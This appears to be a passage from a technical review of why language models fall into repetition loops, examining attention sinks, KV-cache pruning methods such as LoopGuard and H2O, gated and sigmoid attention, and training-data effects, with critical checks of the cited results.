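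The length of the repeated passage probably matters too. The convergence theorem covers a single word repeated many times. The words in a repeated sentence have different value vectors, so a head that attends to several of them still outputs a mixture, which has no reason to resemble a word standing alone. Hu and colleagues showed that the representations of repeated passages also approach a limit, but that limit can make another copy more likely.

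The closest comparison is Chen and Wang's test with up to 200 copies of a sentence or short structured passage. For between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 gave the model no chance of leaving the repetition during the last ten copies. A 20-token sentence repeated 200 times fills 4,000 tokens, as many as Llama-3-8B needed to turn a single repeated word into a sink. A large amount of repeated text is therefore not enough to release a model from repetition. But 200 copies is fewer than the 450 that LLaMA-1 needed, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of passage length from that of the number of copies.

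A better test would repeat one word, a pair of words and a full sentence the same number of times, and record the activity of the sink neurons as well as the next-token probabilities. The effect may also occur with some repeated pairs of words. In Llama-2, Yona and colleagues found that some pairs of different tokens also produce very large hidden states, because the same first-layer head handles both tokens.

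If the tokens are identical from the start, the model's internal states are the same whether the model or the user wrote the repeated text. Mahaut and Franzon compared natural loops with prompted copying. The probability of the next token in the cycle started much lower for prompted copying but approached certainty in both cases within ten cycles. Supplied text can therefore sustain repetition, as *FOCUS & RePAIR* also found. However, Mahaut and Franzon excluded cycles of a single token, so they didn't test the case in which divergence occurs.

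Long runs of one digit in a model's own output would be a useful test of that case. *Circular Reasoning* studied numerical loops, but its plots of attention to earlier identical tokens exclude attention sinks, so they can't show whether a repeated digit becomes one.

### The same attention, different outcomes

Attention to repeated text can rise while the model becomes less likely to repeat it. Wang also placed the repeated word before an unfinished sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", and measured the probability that the word would complete it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this probability peaked at 12.5% with five copies and fell to 6.2% with 30. In a smaller sample of words, attention to the repeated block grew from about 11% with three copies to 47% with 30. In all 13 models, the probability fell after an early peak, but Wang doesn't attribute the fall to attention sinks.

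The information a head copies from repeated tokens may matter more than how much it attends to them. If the value vectors of repeated words become as small as those of ordinary sinks, heads that attend to these words will do little to promote another copy. An induction head that puts the same attention weight on a normal token can strongly promote the next word. Yona and colleagues averaged attention over all heads and didn't compare these contributions, so this explanation still needs testing.

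A model can also stop one repetition and then start another. Soon after LLaMA-1 stopped writing "poem", it began alternating between two sentences, one about social change and one about industry and population growth, and continued until the example ended.

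## Removing repeated text from the model's memory

Deleting repeated text from the KV cache stops a model from reading that text, without changing any attention head. Xu and colleagues built LoopGuard, which monitors a model's output for signs of a loop and then removes the repeated part from the cache. It nearly eliminated loops in two small models. They describe this as breaking a cycle that locked heads drive. But deleting the repeated text should also help when heads work normally, so LoopGuard's success is weak evidence of locking.

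### How software chooses what to keep

Many systems already delete cache entries to save memory, following a rule called a cache policy. A full cache keeps every entry. Reusing a full cache can't by itself stabilize loops, although Xu and colleagues write that reusing the cache does so. The stored keys and values are the ones the model would otherwise recompute, so apart from rounding errors, it would write the same loop without a cache. A policy can affect loops only by deleting entries or changing their positions.

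StreamingLLM, which Xiao and colleagues developed to repair window attention, keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones, and numbers them by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, the model treats them as tokens 0 to 6. StreamingLLM chooses which tokens to keep without using attention weights, so a head locked onto a span of text can't influence the choice.

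In *H2O*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) proposed choosing which tokens to keep in the cache partly by how much attention they had received. Half of the cache holds the most recent tokens, and the other half holds the tokens that have received the most attention in total. On most of their tasks, a cache a fifth of the normal size worked about as well as a full one.

Xu and colleagues argue that this policy makes loops worse. If heads attend to repeated tokens, those tokens build up high totals, so H2O keeps them and deletes more varied text, leaving the heads little else to attend to. This could happen without locking. In the earlier counting example, each token that matched the head's query received about 148 times the weight of each non-matching token. H2O would keep the matches and delete the rest, even though the head never changed. But new copies are at a disadvantage because they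 start with a total of zero, while older tokens have had many steps to build theirs up.

There is some direct evidence that attention-based policies keep repeated text. *R-KV* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined SnapKV, which ranks tokens by the attention they get from the latest ones. A reasoning model working on a problem about a class of 30 students repeatedly concluded that three students were leaving early, and SnapKV kept many of these restatements. R-KV's own policy penalizes any token whose key closely resembles others in the cache. However, Zhang and colleagues found fewer repeated words with H2O than with a full cache, though they based this on sample outputs.

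### A benchmark built to cause loops

Xu and colleagues adapted the 500 prompts in cache LoopBench from an existing collection of long-text tasks. The 300 extraction prompts average 3,853 tokens. The 200 recursive prompts, which tell the model to keep revising its interpretation of a story, average 5,376 tokens. Each recursive prompt ends with one or two finished rounds and breaks off at the heading of the next draft, so the model has to continue the cycle.

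A run counts as a loop if it meets three conditions:

- Distinct tokens make up at most 20% of the output.
- A standard compression program shrinks the output to 12% of its size or less.
- The output is at least 2,480 tokens long, just short of the 2,500-token limit.

By this definition, a run that repeats itself for 1,000 tokens and then stops is not a loop. The length condition is also little help in identifying loops on the recursive prompts, because a model that follows the instruction never stops. Only the first two conditions can distinguish a stuck model from one that is following the instruction, and a model following the instruction will reuse the same headings and phrases in every round.

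### How LoopGuard detects and prunes

LoopGuard's detector computes three signals:

- Distinct tokens make up less than 20% of the last 256.
- Those 256 tokens compress to less than 12% of their size.
- The model has given its top choice a probability above 0.9 for at least six steps in a row.

At least two of these must hold. As evidence that the repetition is persisting, LoopGuard also requires either that the output has contained almost nothing new for several steps or that the end of the text matches what came just before it. It doesn't act in the first 64 tokens, and it waits 32 steps after each intervention. None of these tests uses attention weights, so LoopGuard would respond the same way to a loop in which no head had locked.

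When the detector fires, LoopGuard cuts the cache to at most 1,024 tokens. It keeps the first 32 tokens of the prompt, an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and a sample of the recent text without the repeated blocks. If the repetition soon returns, it keeps less of the recent text. It deletes tokens across all layers and does not single out heads whose attention has narrowed.

### Results on two small models

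The table shows the share of runs that looped. StreamingLLM and H2O also had caches of 1,024 tokens.

| Cache policy | Qwen3-1.7B, extraction | Llama3.2-1B, extraction | Qwen3-1.7B, recursive | Llama3.2-1B, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 100% | 100% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| StreamingLLM | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| H2O | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| LoopGuard | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

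Some of these figures can't be exactly right. Xu and colleagues ran each prompt three times and got identical outputs, so with 200 recursive prompts every rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, but six of the eight are not. The discrepancies are tiny compared with LoopGuard's effect, but they matter more for the small differences between the other policies.

LoopGuard's detector uses the same two thresholds, for variety and compression, that Xu and colleagues later use to decide whether the output contains a loop. LoopGuard therefore intervenes when the output starts to fail their test. A separate measure, such as the number of exact repeats of a 30-word passage, would have made the comparison fairer.

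The quality of the outputs is also unclear. With LoopGuard, runs ended after 1,326 to 1,457 tokens on average, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the model stopping naturally once its variety had recovered. On the recursive prompts, though, stopping means the model no longer followed the instruction. The story comes first in these prompts, so the 32 protected tokens contain its opening words, and at most a few scattered tokens from the instruction survive the pruning. Losing the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because StreamingLLM also loses it after about 1,000 tokens of output and keeps looping. But by then StreamingLLM's cache is full of the model's own recent rounds, which the model can copy.

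The extraction results raise a similar doubt. In the entries that Xu and colleagues print, more than half of the tokens are punctuation, field names and labels that every entry shares, so distinct tokens should make up well under half of a correct list. Distinct tokens averaged 53% of LoopGuard's outputs for Qwen3-1.7B and 50% for Llama3.2-1B, which suggests that many outputs were not the requested list. Xu and colleagues don't report how many people, organizations and places the models identified correctly.

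#### Constant pruning

Xu and colleagues also tested simpler versions of LoopGuard.

| Version | Runs that loop | Interventions per run | Interventions that came early |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 100% | 0 | – |
| Constant pruning | 79.8% | 12.5 | 57.6% |
| Triggered by high confidence alone | 35.4% | 7.6 | 21.2% |
| Full LoopGuard | 1.3% | 4.8 | 1.7% |

They conclude that pruning must be well timed and targeted. The comparison supports the claim about timing better than the claim about targeting. They don't explain whether constant pruning also removed repeated blocks. If it only thinned out the text, it would leave part of every copy in place. A better control would intervene at the same moments as LoopGuard but delete the same amount of non-repeated text.

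Even the full version intervened almost five times per run, mostly between 800 and 1,300 tokens, so the models often began repeating themselves again after pruning. In the upper layers, the keys and values of the remaining tokens still contain information that the model copied from the deleted ones, which may be part of the reason.

#### Question answering

Xu and colleagues checked for side effects with 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They scored answers by F1, which measures how well the words of an answer match the reference answer. LoopGuard scored 53.6, the full cache 50.5, H2O 33.7 and StreamingLLM 21.1.

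The low scores of H2O and StreamingLLM are unsurprising, since both delete parts of the passages before the model has answered. LoopGuard deletes nothing until it detects a loop, so the model presumably had the whole prompt available. LoopGuard's lead over the full cache is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues suggest that pruning removed distracting text, but LoopGuard can't prune before the 64th token of an answer, and most answers to such questions are a name or a date. On answers that short, it should score the same as a full cache.

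### Whether deleting text feeds loops

Models loop even with the full cache, so loops don't depend on deletion. On the extraction prompts, every policy except LoopGuard looped every time, so those results can't show whether H2O made looping worse. On the recursive prompts, H2O looped more often than the full cache by 6.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 5.3 in Llama3.2-1B. StreamingLLM, which ignores attention scores when choosing what to delete, looped 3.7 points more often than the full cache in each model. The feedback through attention scores that Xu and colleagues propose could therefore explain at most 2.6 points of H2O's increase in Qwen3-1.7B and 1.6 in Llama3.2-1B.

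The sample outputs don't fit the proposal well either. Xu and colleagues print each policy's output for only one prompt. On that prompt, the model repeated a single entry over and over with the full cache. With H2O, it cycled through a changing list of government departments, including Agriculture, Energy and Commerce. If H2O made attention heads focus more strongly on a narrow span, one would expect H2O to produce the shorter cycle.

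*EpiKV* (Kolawole and Smith, 2026) provides a more informative comparison because its models loop only some of the time. Kolawole and Smith ran two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 495 competition math problems, with greedy decoding and a cache of 1,024 tokens. They treat reaching the limit of 8,192 tokens without an answer as a sign of looping, and the table shows how many runs did so. Most of these runs also reached the limit when it was doubled.

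| Cache policy | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 89 | 55 |
| H2O | 97 | 124 |
| RaaS, which keeps tokens that the model still attends to | 87 | 99 |
| EpiKV without recent attention | 122 | 93 |
| EpiKV | 91 | 73 |

H2O more than doubled the number of endless runs in the Qwen model but barely changed it in the Llama model. This is better evidence than LoopBench offers that deletion can make loops more common, though the size of the effect depends on the model.

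The last two rows bear more directly on head locking. EpiKV scores each token by how much it changed the model's internal state when the model wrote it. To decide what to keep, the full version also measures how strongly the eight latest tokens attend to each cached token in one layer. This addition produced fewer loops in both models, whereas it should have produced more if attention during generation tended to lock onto repeated text. In one example, the model without the addition found the correct answer, 2220, wrote "which is 2220" 279 times and then wrote the digit 2 until it reached the limit. With the addition, it checked the answer and stopped. Kolawole and Smith conclude that a model can stop when the tokens it is using are still in the cache. However, their result mostly concerns how loops start. Once a loop is established, the latest tokens may well attend to repeated text, and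 the same rule would then keep that text in the cache.

How the remaining tokens are numbered can matter as much as which tokens are kept. In tests of H2O with a 512-token cache on 100 of the problems, 38 runs reached the limit when the remaining tokens kept their original positions, and all 100 did when the software renumbered them. The two sets of runs used different hardware and software, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Xu and colleagues don't say which numbering their version of H2O used, so renumbering could have caused some of the harm they attribute to attention scores.

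A model can also start looping because the software deleted cache entries it needed. In *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, Chang, Fu and colleagues (2026) deleted the entries with the largest value vectors from Qwen3-4B's cache. Accuracy on grade-school math problems fell to 14.3%, compared with 53.2% when they deleted entries at random, and the model tended to keep reconsidering its work without ever reaching an answer. Kolawole and Smith found that protecting such entries changed neither looping nor accuracy in their two models, so this cause may be specific to certain models. In Qwen3-4B, though, the missing entries set off the loops, and no head had to narrow its attention to a short span of text first.

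### Why success does not single out heads

In a transformer, information passes from one token to another only through attention, so deleting a token from the cache changes the input to everything that follows, including the feed-forward networks. If repetition neurons sustain a loop, deleting the repeated text removes the pattern they respond to. If the model has learned that text repeated ten times will repeat again, deleting nine of the copies weakens that evidence. Induction heads would have fewer earlier copies to attend to. All of these explanations, like head locking, predict that LoopGuard should work.

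The experiment does support the weaker claim that repeated text in the context helps keep a loop going. *FOCUS & RePAIR* reached the same conclusion by adding copies to the input instead of removing them.

The cache stores separate keys and values for different heads, which allows a more specific test. Researchers could delete the repeated text from the caches of only the heads that have narrowed, then compare the result with deleting it from the caches of an equal number of other heads instead. In many models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so the test would have to treat each such group as a unit. If the loop stopped only when the narrowed heads lost access to the text, that would be good evidence for head locking.

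Random deletion would be another useful control. *Random Attention* (2026) kept the prompt and deleted other entries at random within each head, which matched the best deletion policies on four models and six tasks. If deleting random entries when a loop is detected also stopped most loops, disturbing the context would be enough, without targeting the repeated span.

The conditions of the LoopGuard experiment also limit how far its results apply. Both models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the prompts were chosen to make them fail. Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding to make the loops reproducible, which is reasonable, but Qwen's *Quickstart*, the developers' guide to Qwen3, warns against it in the models' thinking mode because it can cause "endless repetitions", and recommends sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Xu and colleagues don't state whether thinking mode was on. They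 also didn't compare LoopGuard with sampling or a repetition penalty, either of which is simpler than pruning the cache, although *Circular Reasoning* notes that more randomness often makes reasoning less accurate.

### A correction at the output layer

Fan, Ma and Li's Bayesian repetition penalty, from July 2026, changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens and leaves the cache unchanged. Fan and colleagues present it as a cure for "attention collapse", their name for repeated output, but report no attention weights, entropy or maps from before or after the correction. They assume that feedback through attention causes the repetition.

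The penalty compares how often a token has appeared with how often it normally would. If a token appears $m$ times among $n$ tokens and its usual frequency is $p$, the penalty multiplies its probability by

$$R=\frac{f(m)}{f(np)},\qquad f(k)=\frac{p\,(n+1-k)}{p\,(n+1-k)+(k+1)(1-p)} .$$

Suppose a word that normally makes up 1% of a text appears 10 times in 100 tokens. Then $f(10)$ is 0.077 and $f(1)$ is 0.336, so $R$ is 0.23, and the word's probability falls to less than a quarter of what it was. A word that appears exactly as often as expected has an $R$ of 1 and keeps its probability.

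Fan and colleagues use this formula to calculate corrections during training, not while the model writes. They average the corrections into a bias, a fixed amount for each token that the model adds to that token's score at every step. The bias makes overused words less likely whether or not the text is repeating, so it can't respond to a loop in progress.

To test the correction, they first damaged Qwen2.5-1.5B on purpose by training it on Wikipedia text for 12,000 steps, until it gave nearly fixed, formulaic answers. They then trained it for another 3,000 steps, with or without the correction. Without it, 7.3% of two-token sequences were repeats, and the longest run of a single token averaged 6.5. With the strongest correction, no two-token sequence repeated and no token appeared twice in a row.

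If this result holds up, repetition can be reduced without targeting the heads directly. Once the model produces a different token, the heads process different text, so their attention would change too. But all the versions went through further training, which could have altered the heads, and Fan and colleagues didn't check whether it had.

The evidence is thin. It comes from four prompts with 128 tokens of output each, so a single output in which 29% of the sequences were repeats could have produced the whole 7.3%. Fan and colleagues write that the correction preserved the quality of the text, but they report only measures of repetition and variety. A repetition score of exactly zero may even be a bad sign, because ordinary English often repeats pairs such as "of the" within 128 tokens, and their method deliberately makes common words less likely.

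One of the paper's measures also casts doubt on the recovery. The "freeze index" is the average difference between a model's answers to the same prompt at successive points in training. The paper cites a low value, about 0.10, as a sign that the damaged model had collapsed. Yet the strongest correction lowered the index from 0.1453 without correction to 0.1004, and the paper counts this as an improvement.

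## Changing the training or the architecture

LoopGuard and the head-removal experiments changed models after training. Changing a model's training or design is a stronger test of whether concentrated attention is inherent to transformers. Heavy attention to the first token is easy to remove. Transformers with little of it predict text about as well as ordinary ones, and at least one model from a family built this way still loops. These experiments are weaker evidence about head locking, because most of them measured only the attention weight on the first token.

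### When sinks appear during training

Gu and colleagues trained a series of small models, changing one thing at a time. Their standard model used the LLaMA2 design and had about 60 million parameters. They trained it on 5 billion tokens over 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became more common. By the end of training, 18% of heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3.

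Sinks formed only in models that had learned reasonably well. With a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, they appeared later and in fewer heads. They disappeared when the team sharply cut the amount of training text but kept the number of steps the same.

Weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, had a less regular effect.

| Weight decay | Sink rate | Loss on new text |
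|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 (standard) | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.1% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

Raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.5 nearly tripled the sink rate and made predictions slightly worse. At 2.0 and above, the model learned poorly and sinks became rare. Two models with the same design and training text can therefore differ greatly in how concentrated their heads are. If concentration of any kind promoted looping, the model with a weight decay of 0.5 should loop more than the one with none. Gu and colleagues compared the models' sinks and loss, but not how often they looped.

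The training text also affects which token becomes the sink. When the team replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, 14% of heads had a sink on the second token and 2% had one on the first. When every text had the same token in second or third place, the sink moved there. The method of encoding position mattered less. Sinks appeared with all six methods the team tried, including one that gave the model no explicit position information, and RoPE produced the lowest rate.

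### Attention weights that need not sum to 1

In Ran-Milo's theorem, sinks arise because a head's weights must sum to 1. Gu and colleagues tested the same idea in trained language models. In one version, they gave every head an extra key that didn't belong to any token and had a value vector of zero, so weight placed on it added nothing to the output. This hardly changed the loss, but about 73% of heads gave the extra key an average weight above 0.3, and none gave the first token that much.

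When the team gave the extra key a large fixed value vector instead of zero, only 1.5% of heads used it as a sink, and 26% went back to using the first token. This fits the explanation that unused attention weight goes where it changes the output least.

The team also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 without reference to the other tokens:

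$$a_{t,i}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)} .$$

A head with nothing useful to attend to can now give every token a weight near zero. The team calculated a sink rate for these models by dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights after the model had computed them.

| Attention function | Sink rate | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | 0.4% | 3.70 |
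| Sigmoid, divided by the sum of the weights | 30.2% | 3.74 |

The control in the last row keeps the sigmoid but restores the rule that weights sum to 1, and the sinks return. In models with 1 billion parameters, switching from softmax to the plain sigmoid cut the sink rate from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised the loss only from 3.07 to 3.10. This is strong evidence that the rule causes much of the first-token concentration, at least at this size.

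Removing the rule wouldn't necessarily make loops less common. In the earlier counting example, 20 matching tokens received 75% of a softmax head's weight, and more copies could not have raised the total above 100%. A sigmoid head has no such limit. If it gives each match a weight of 0.9, the weights on 20 matches add up to 18, and if their value vectors are similar, the head's output is 20 times as large as with one match. Later rescaling would limit the effect, but a sigmoid head could still respond more strongly to repeated text than a softmax head does.

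#### An extra term in the softmax

A smaller change keeps the softmax but adds a term to the sum that it divides by. Su and colleagues describe a version called Softmax-1, in which the extra term is 1:

$$a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(s_{t,i})}{1+\sum_{j\le t}\exp(s_{t,j})},$$

where $s_{t,i}$ is the head's score for token $i$. If ten tokens all score −3, their exponentials add up to 0.50 and they share a third of the weight. The other two thirds go nowhere. In the work that introduced this function, it cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

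The gpt-oss models, which kept their sink on repeated copies of "the", have a learned term in the same place. This term doesn't prevent loops, since the 20-billion-parameter version looped on 22% of the reasoning LoopBench, within the range of the other open reasoning models. Telling whether the term made loops more or less frequent would require a copy of gpt-oss without it.

### Gated attention

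Another approach lets a model turn each head's output down directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output by a gate, a learned value between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token:

$$o_t'=o_t\odot\sigma(x_tW).$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token's representation as it enters the attention layer, $W$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. If the gate is 0.05, only 5% of the output reaches the residual stream, wherever the head attends, so the head no longer has to attend to a sink to keep its output small.

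The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, compared several gates in a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. The models in the table were trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| A value for each entry of each head's output | 0.12 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
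| One value per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| Values shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| Values that don't depend on the text | 0.34 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Values that can't fall below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The sink nearly disappears only when the gate can switch individual heads almost off, and can do so at some tokens but not others. A gate that can't fall below 0.5 leaves the sink almost unchanged. The idle-head explanation predicts both results. Perplexity improved with every gate, so a good language model doesn't need a first-token sink.

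The gates also helped with long texts. After Qiu and colleagues extended two smaller models to handle inputs of 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the ordinary one scored 31.7. They suggest that the ordinary model relied on its sink to regulate attention and that the sink adapted poorly to the change in RoPE.

A model without first-token sinks can still have concentrated heads. In layer 21, the first token received 83% of the attention in the ordinary model and 4% in the gated model. But in the last layer, the gate strengthened the model's existing tendency to attend to individual tokens. When the sink is removed, some of its attention can shift to another narrow span. Counting sinks wouldn't detect this, so these results don't show that gated models have fewer locked heads.

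#### Looping with gated attention

According to Su and colleagues, Qwen adopted this kind of gate in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. A model from a family with gated attention can still loop, as Qwen3.5-4B often did on the prompts used to compare loop detectors.

If the gate works in Qwen3.5-4B as it did in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, heavy attention to the first token isn't needed for looping. This doesn't show whether heads in such a model narrow onto recent text during a loop, or whether an ungated version would loop more. Those experiments come close to the right comparison because they include gated and ordinary models with the same number of parameters and the same training text. Running both on the same long prompts under greedy decoding would show how the gate affects looping, and recording each head's weight on recent tokens during those runs would also test head locking.

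### BLOOM's first-token heads

The BLOOM models, released in 2022, encode position with ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The penalty grows faster with distance in some heads than in others. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) examined four BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters and classed 31% to 44% of their heads as collapsed onto the first token.

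Schallon slightly overstates how much these heads collapse by saying they attend almost entirely to the first token. A head counted as collapsed if it put more than half of its attention weight on that token on average. Most of the collapsed heads put more than 80% there, but in the 1.7-billion-parameter model only three of the 384 heads put more than 95% there.

#### Which penalties go with collapse

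Collapse was most common among the heads with the highest numbers in each layer. Schallon attributes this to ALiBi, arguing that these heads have the steepest penalties. The formula in the paper implies the opposite. In a layer with $H$ heads, numbered from 0, the penalty per token of distance is

$$m_h=2^{-8(h+1)/H}.$$

With 16 heads, the penalty is 0.71 for head 0 and 0.0039 for head 15. The paper's appendix lists the same values, so the collapsed heads have the smallest penalties.

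A simpler explanation is that only heads with mild penalties can reach the first token. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty multiplies a token's exponentiated score by about 0.68 in head 15 and by about $10^{-31}$ in head 0. Head 0 can't use a distant first token as a sink, however well the token's key matches the query. Mild penalties would then allow first-token sinks but not cause them. Gu and colleagues' models without ALiBi also have sinks, which suggests that something else causes them.

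Some heads in BLOOM may focus narrowly on recent text by design, because their penalties are steep. If all tokens matched head 0's query equally well, the penalty alone would put about 97% of the head's weight on the last five tokens, whether or not the text was repeating. The head's attention entropy would be about 1.37. Schallon flags a head as having low entropy only below 0.5, so this head would count as healthy. A study of loops in this family would have to check for such built-in focus before describing any head as locked.

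#### Retraining the collapsed heads

Schallon then tried to revive the collapsed heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. He gave their query, key and value weights new random values, set their output weights to zero so that they wouldn't disturb the model at first, and trained only those heads. After two rounds, the number of healthy heads rose from 242 to 379. Training the collapsed heads without resetting their weights revived none of them, even after 15 passes through the training text.

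The effect on the model's predictions was mixed. The table gives perplexity on text that wasn't used for training.

| Model | 12 varied prompts | 50 web texts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.5 | 32.4 |
| Heads retrained on a specialized collection | 28.8 | 74.1 |
| Heads retrained on web text | 29.6 | 29.3 |

The model improved only on text of the same kind as the training text. Schallon interprets this as specialization and argues that the collapsed heads were dormant capacity, not redundant parts. But further training on web text could well improve predictions of web text without reviving any heads. In another experiment, he also retrained 18 mostly healthy heads, and perplexity on the training text briefly fell further than when he retrained only collapsed ones. This makes it harder to attribute the gains to repairing collapsed heads.

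This experiment could have tested directly whether concentrated heads cause loops, because it produced one version of a model with many collapsed heads and another with few. Schallon generated text from 50 prompts with each version and found no degenerate output, but he used sampling and stopped after 100 tokens. Because the original model didn't loop under these conditions, the comparison can't show whether the repair prevents loops.

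### Repetition before attention has developed

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* found that small transformers early in training tended to repeat themselves less as their attention heads became more selective. We would expect the opposite if narrow attention were the usual cause of repetition.

In the main task, the model reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and then writes the sum of each neighboring pair, subtracting 17 whenever the sum is 17 or more. Given 5, 9 and 14, for example, it should write 5, 14 and 6. To write each sum, the model must attend to exactly two numbers, so the researchers could measure how much of its attention was on the right tokens.

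Within about 50 training steps, about 80% of the model's output tokens matched the token that followed them. The hidden states at different positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

The loss barely moved for a while after this, even as attention slowly shifted to the correct tokens. Repetition and similarity were already falling before the loss suddenly dropped.

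They then changed the attention directly, multiplying the weights on the correct tokens by 10 from the first training step. Repetition fell, the model learned faster, and the similarity of the hidden states peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. Multiplying the same weights by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged both the repetition and the similarity. In another test, they started a new model with the attention weights and embeddings from a trained one, and the repetitive phase almost disappeared. Starting with a trained feed-forward network didn't help.

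This is good causal evidence that attention can affect repetition, but the effect is the opposite of what we would expect from head locking, because more attention to a few correct tokens meant less repetition. The main model used linear attention, which has no softmax and allows negative weights, so the rule that weights sum to 1 can't have caused its repetition. Results with softmax were similar.

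The researchers suggest that models repeat themselves at this stage because repetition is easy to learn. When the task was to write the first number repeatedly, the loss fell without a plateau, and a single training step raised the average similarity to about 0.5.

#### Checks on Pythia and OLMo

To see whether language models go through the same phase, the researchers took early saved versions of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and had each write eight-token answers to 100 science questions. Before training, the average similarity of the hidden states was between 0.4 and 0.65. Within a few training steps it rose above 0.9, and many answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2-7B, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

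These checks confirm the repetition and the similar hidden states, but not the role of attention, which the researchers neither measured nor changed in the language models. The earliest repetition may come before heads develop strong sinks. In Gu and colleagues' training runs, sinks appeared only after step 1,000, though the models and training settings differ too much for a precise comparison.

### Repetition in the training text

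An older line of work looks for the cause in the training data. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted the texts in each of five collections by how often they repeated two-word sequences, divided each collection into six parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. More repetitive training text led to more repetitive output, and the models amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

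The team then limited what models could learn from repeated words. During training, they found every sequence of words that occurred more than once in a text and, with probability 0.6, prevented the model from attending to any of its occurrences. They selected sequences separately for each layer and hid nothing when the model generated text. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. The table shows results on Wikipedia articles with greedy decoding.

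| Training | Repeated two-word sequences in output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repeated words hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| Human text, for comparison | 3.6% | – |

Results on legal documents and general web text followed the same pattern. Random hiding helped much less, so the results are fairly strong evidence that attention to repeated words during training teaches a model to repeat. That attention need not be narrow, because a model could learn to copy with heads that spread their weight over every earlier occurrence of a word.

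The method's drawback is higher perplexity. Repeated words carry useful information, especially about a text's subject. When the team hid earlier occurrences of such words from an ordinary GPT-2, the model gave the next occurrence a noticeably lower probability. Hiding earlier occurrences of grammatical words made little difference.

The training text can also change how much a larger model repeats itself, without a change in architecture. LLaMA2-7B repeated 47.8% of its two-word sequences before further training. It repeated 15.1% after training on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, and 54.1% after training on a more repetitive set built from Wikipedia. The two sets differ in much more than repetition, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The models also date from 2023 and earlier, but the result agrees with Pipis and colleagues' more recent finding that a small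 share of looping examples in the training data made a model nearly certain to continue its loops.

### Models that don't write from left to right

Masked diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, usually choosing the highest-confidence tokens first. Every token can attend to every other, including later ones. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) found sinks in all three of the models they studied, but often not at the start of the text.

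In LLaDA-8B, sinks tended to form on punctuation, spaces and blanks, and often stayed in place for several steps before vanishing. In Dream-7B, they often began at the rightmost blank and moved left. In MMaDA-8B, they mostly stayed where they were. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the main sink drifted in LLaDA and Dream but hardly moved in two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. As with ordinary sinks, the moving sink token has the smallest norm of any token, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026). This would limit what it adds to a head's output.

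Rulli and colleagues also blocked attention to the strongest sinks in each head while the models solved grade-school math problems.

| Sinks blocked | Dream-7B | LLaDA-8B | MMaDA-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% | 54% | 85% |
| 1 | 79% | 75% | 53% | 2% |
| 5 | 78% | 73% | 54% | 2% |
| 10 | 75% | 55% | 37% | 1% |

Blocking a single sink ruined Llama's answers but barely affected the diffusion models. Rulli and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model assigns lower confidence to the tokens that depended on the blocked sink and fills in others first. The method could explain part of the difference, because they identified each sink from the previous step, and a moving sink may have moved before they blocked it. It can't explain all of it, because blocking a sink also had little effect on MMaDA, whose sinks mostly stay in place.

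Not all transformers, therefore, depend on one fixed sink. This dependence seems specific to models that write from left to right, in which the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. These experiments didn't test whether diffusion models loop less. Diffusion models lack the step-by-step feedback that keeps an ordinary loop going, yet LLaDA-V, a relative of LLaDA, still repeated common words when researchers added a cache.

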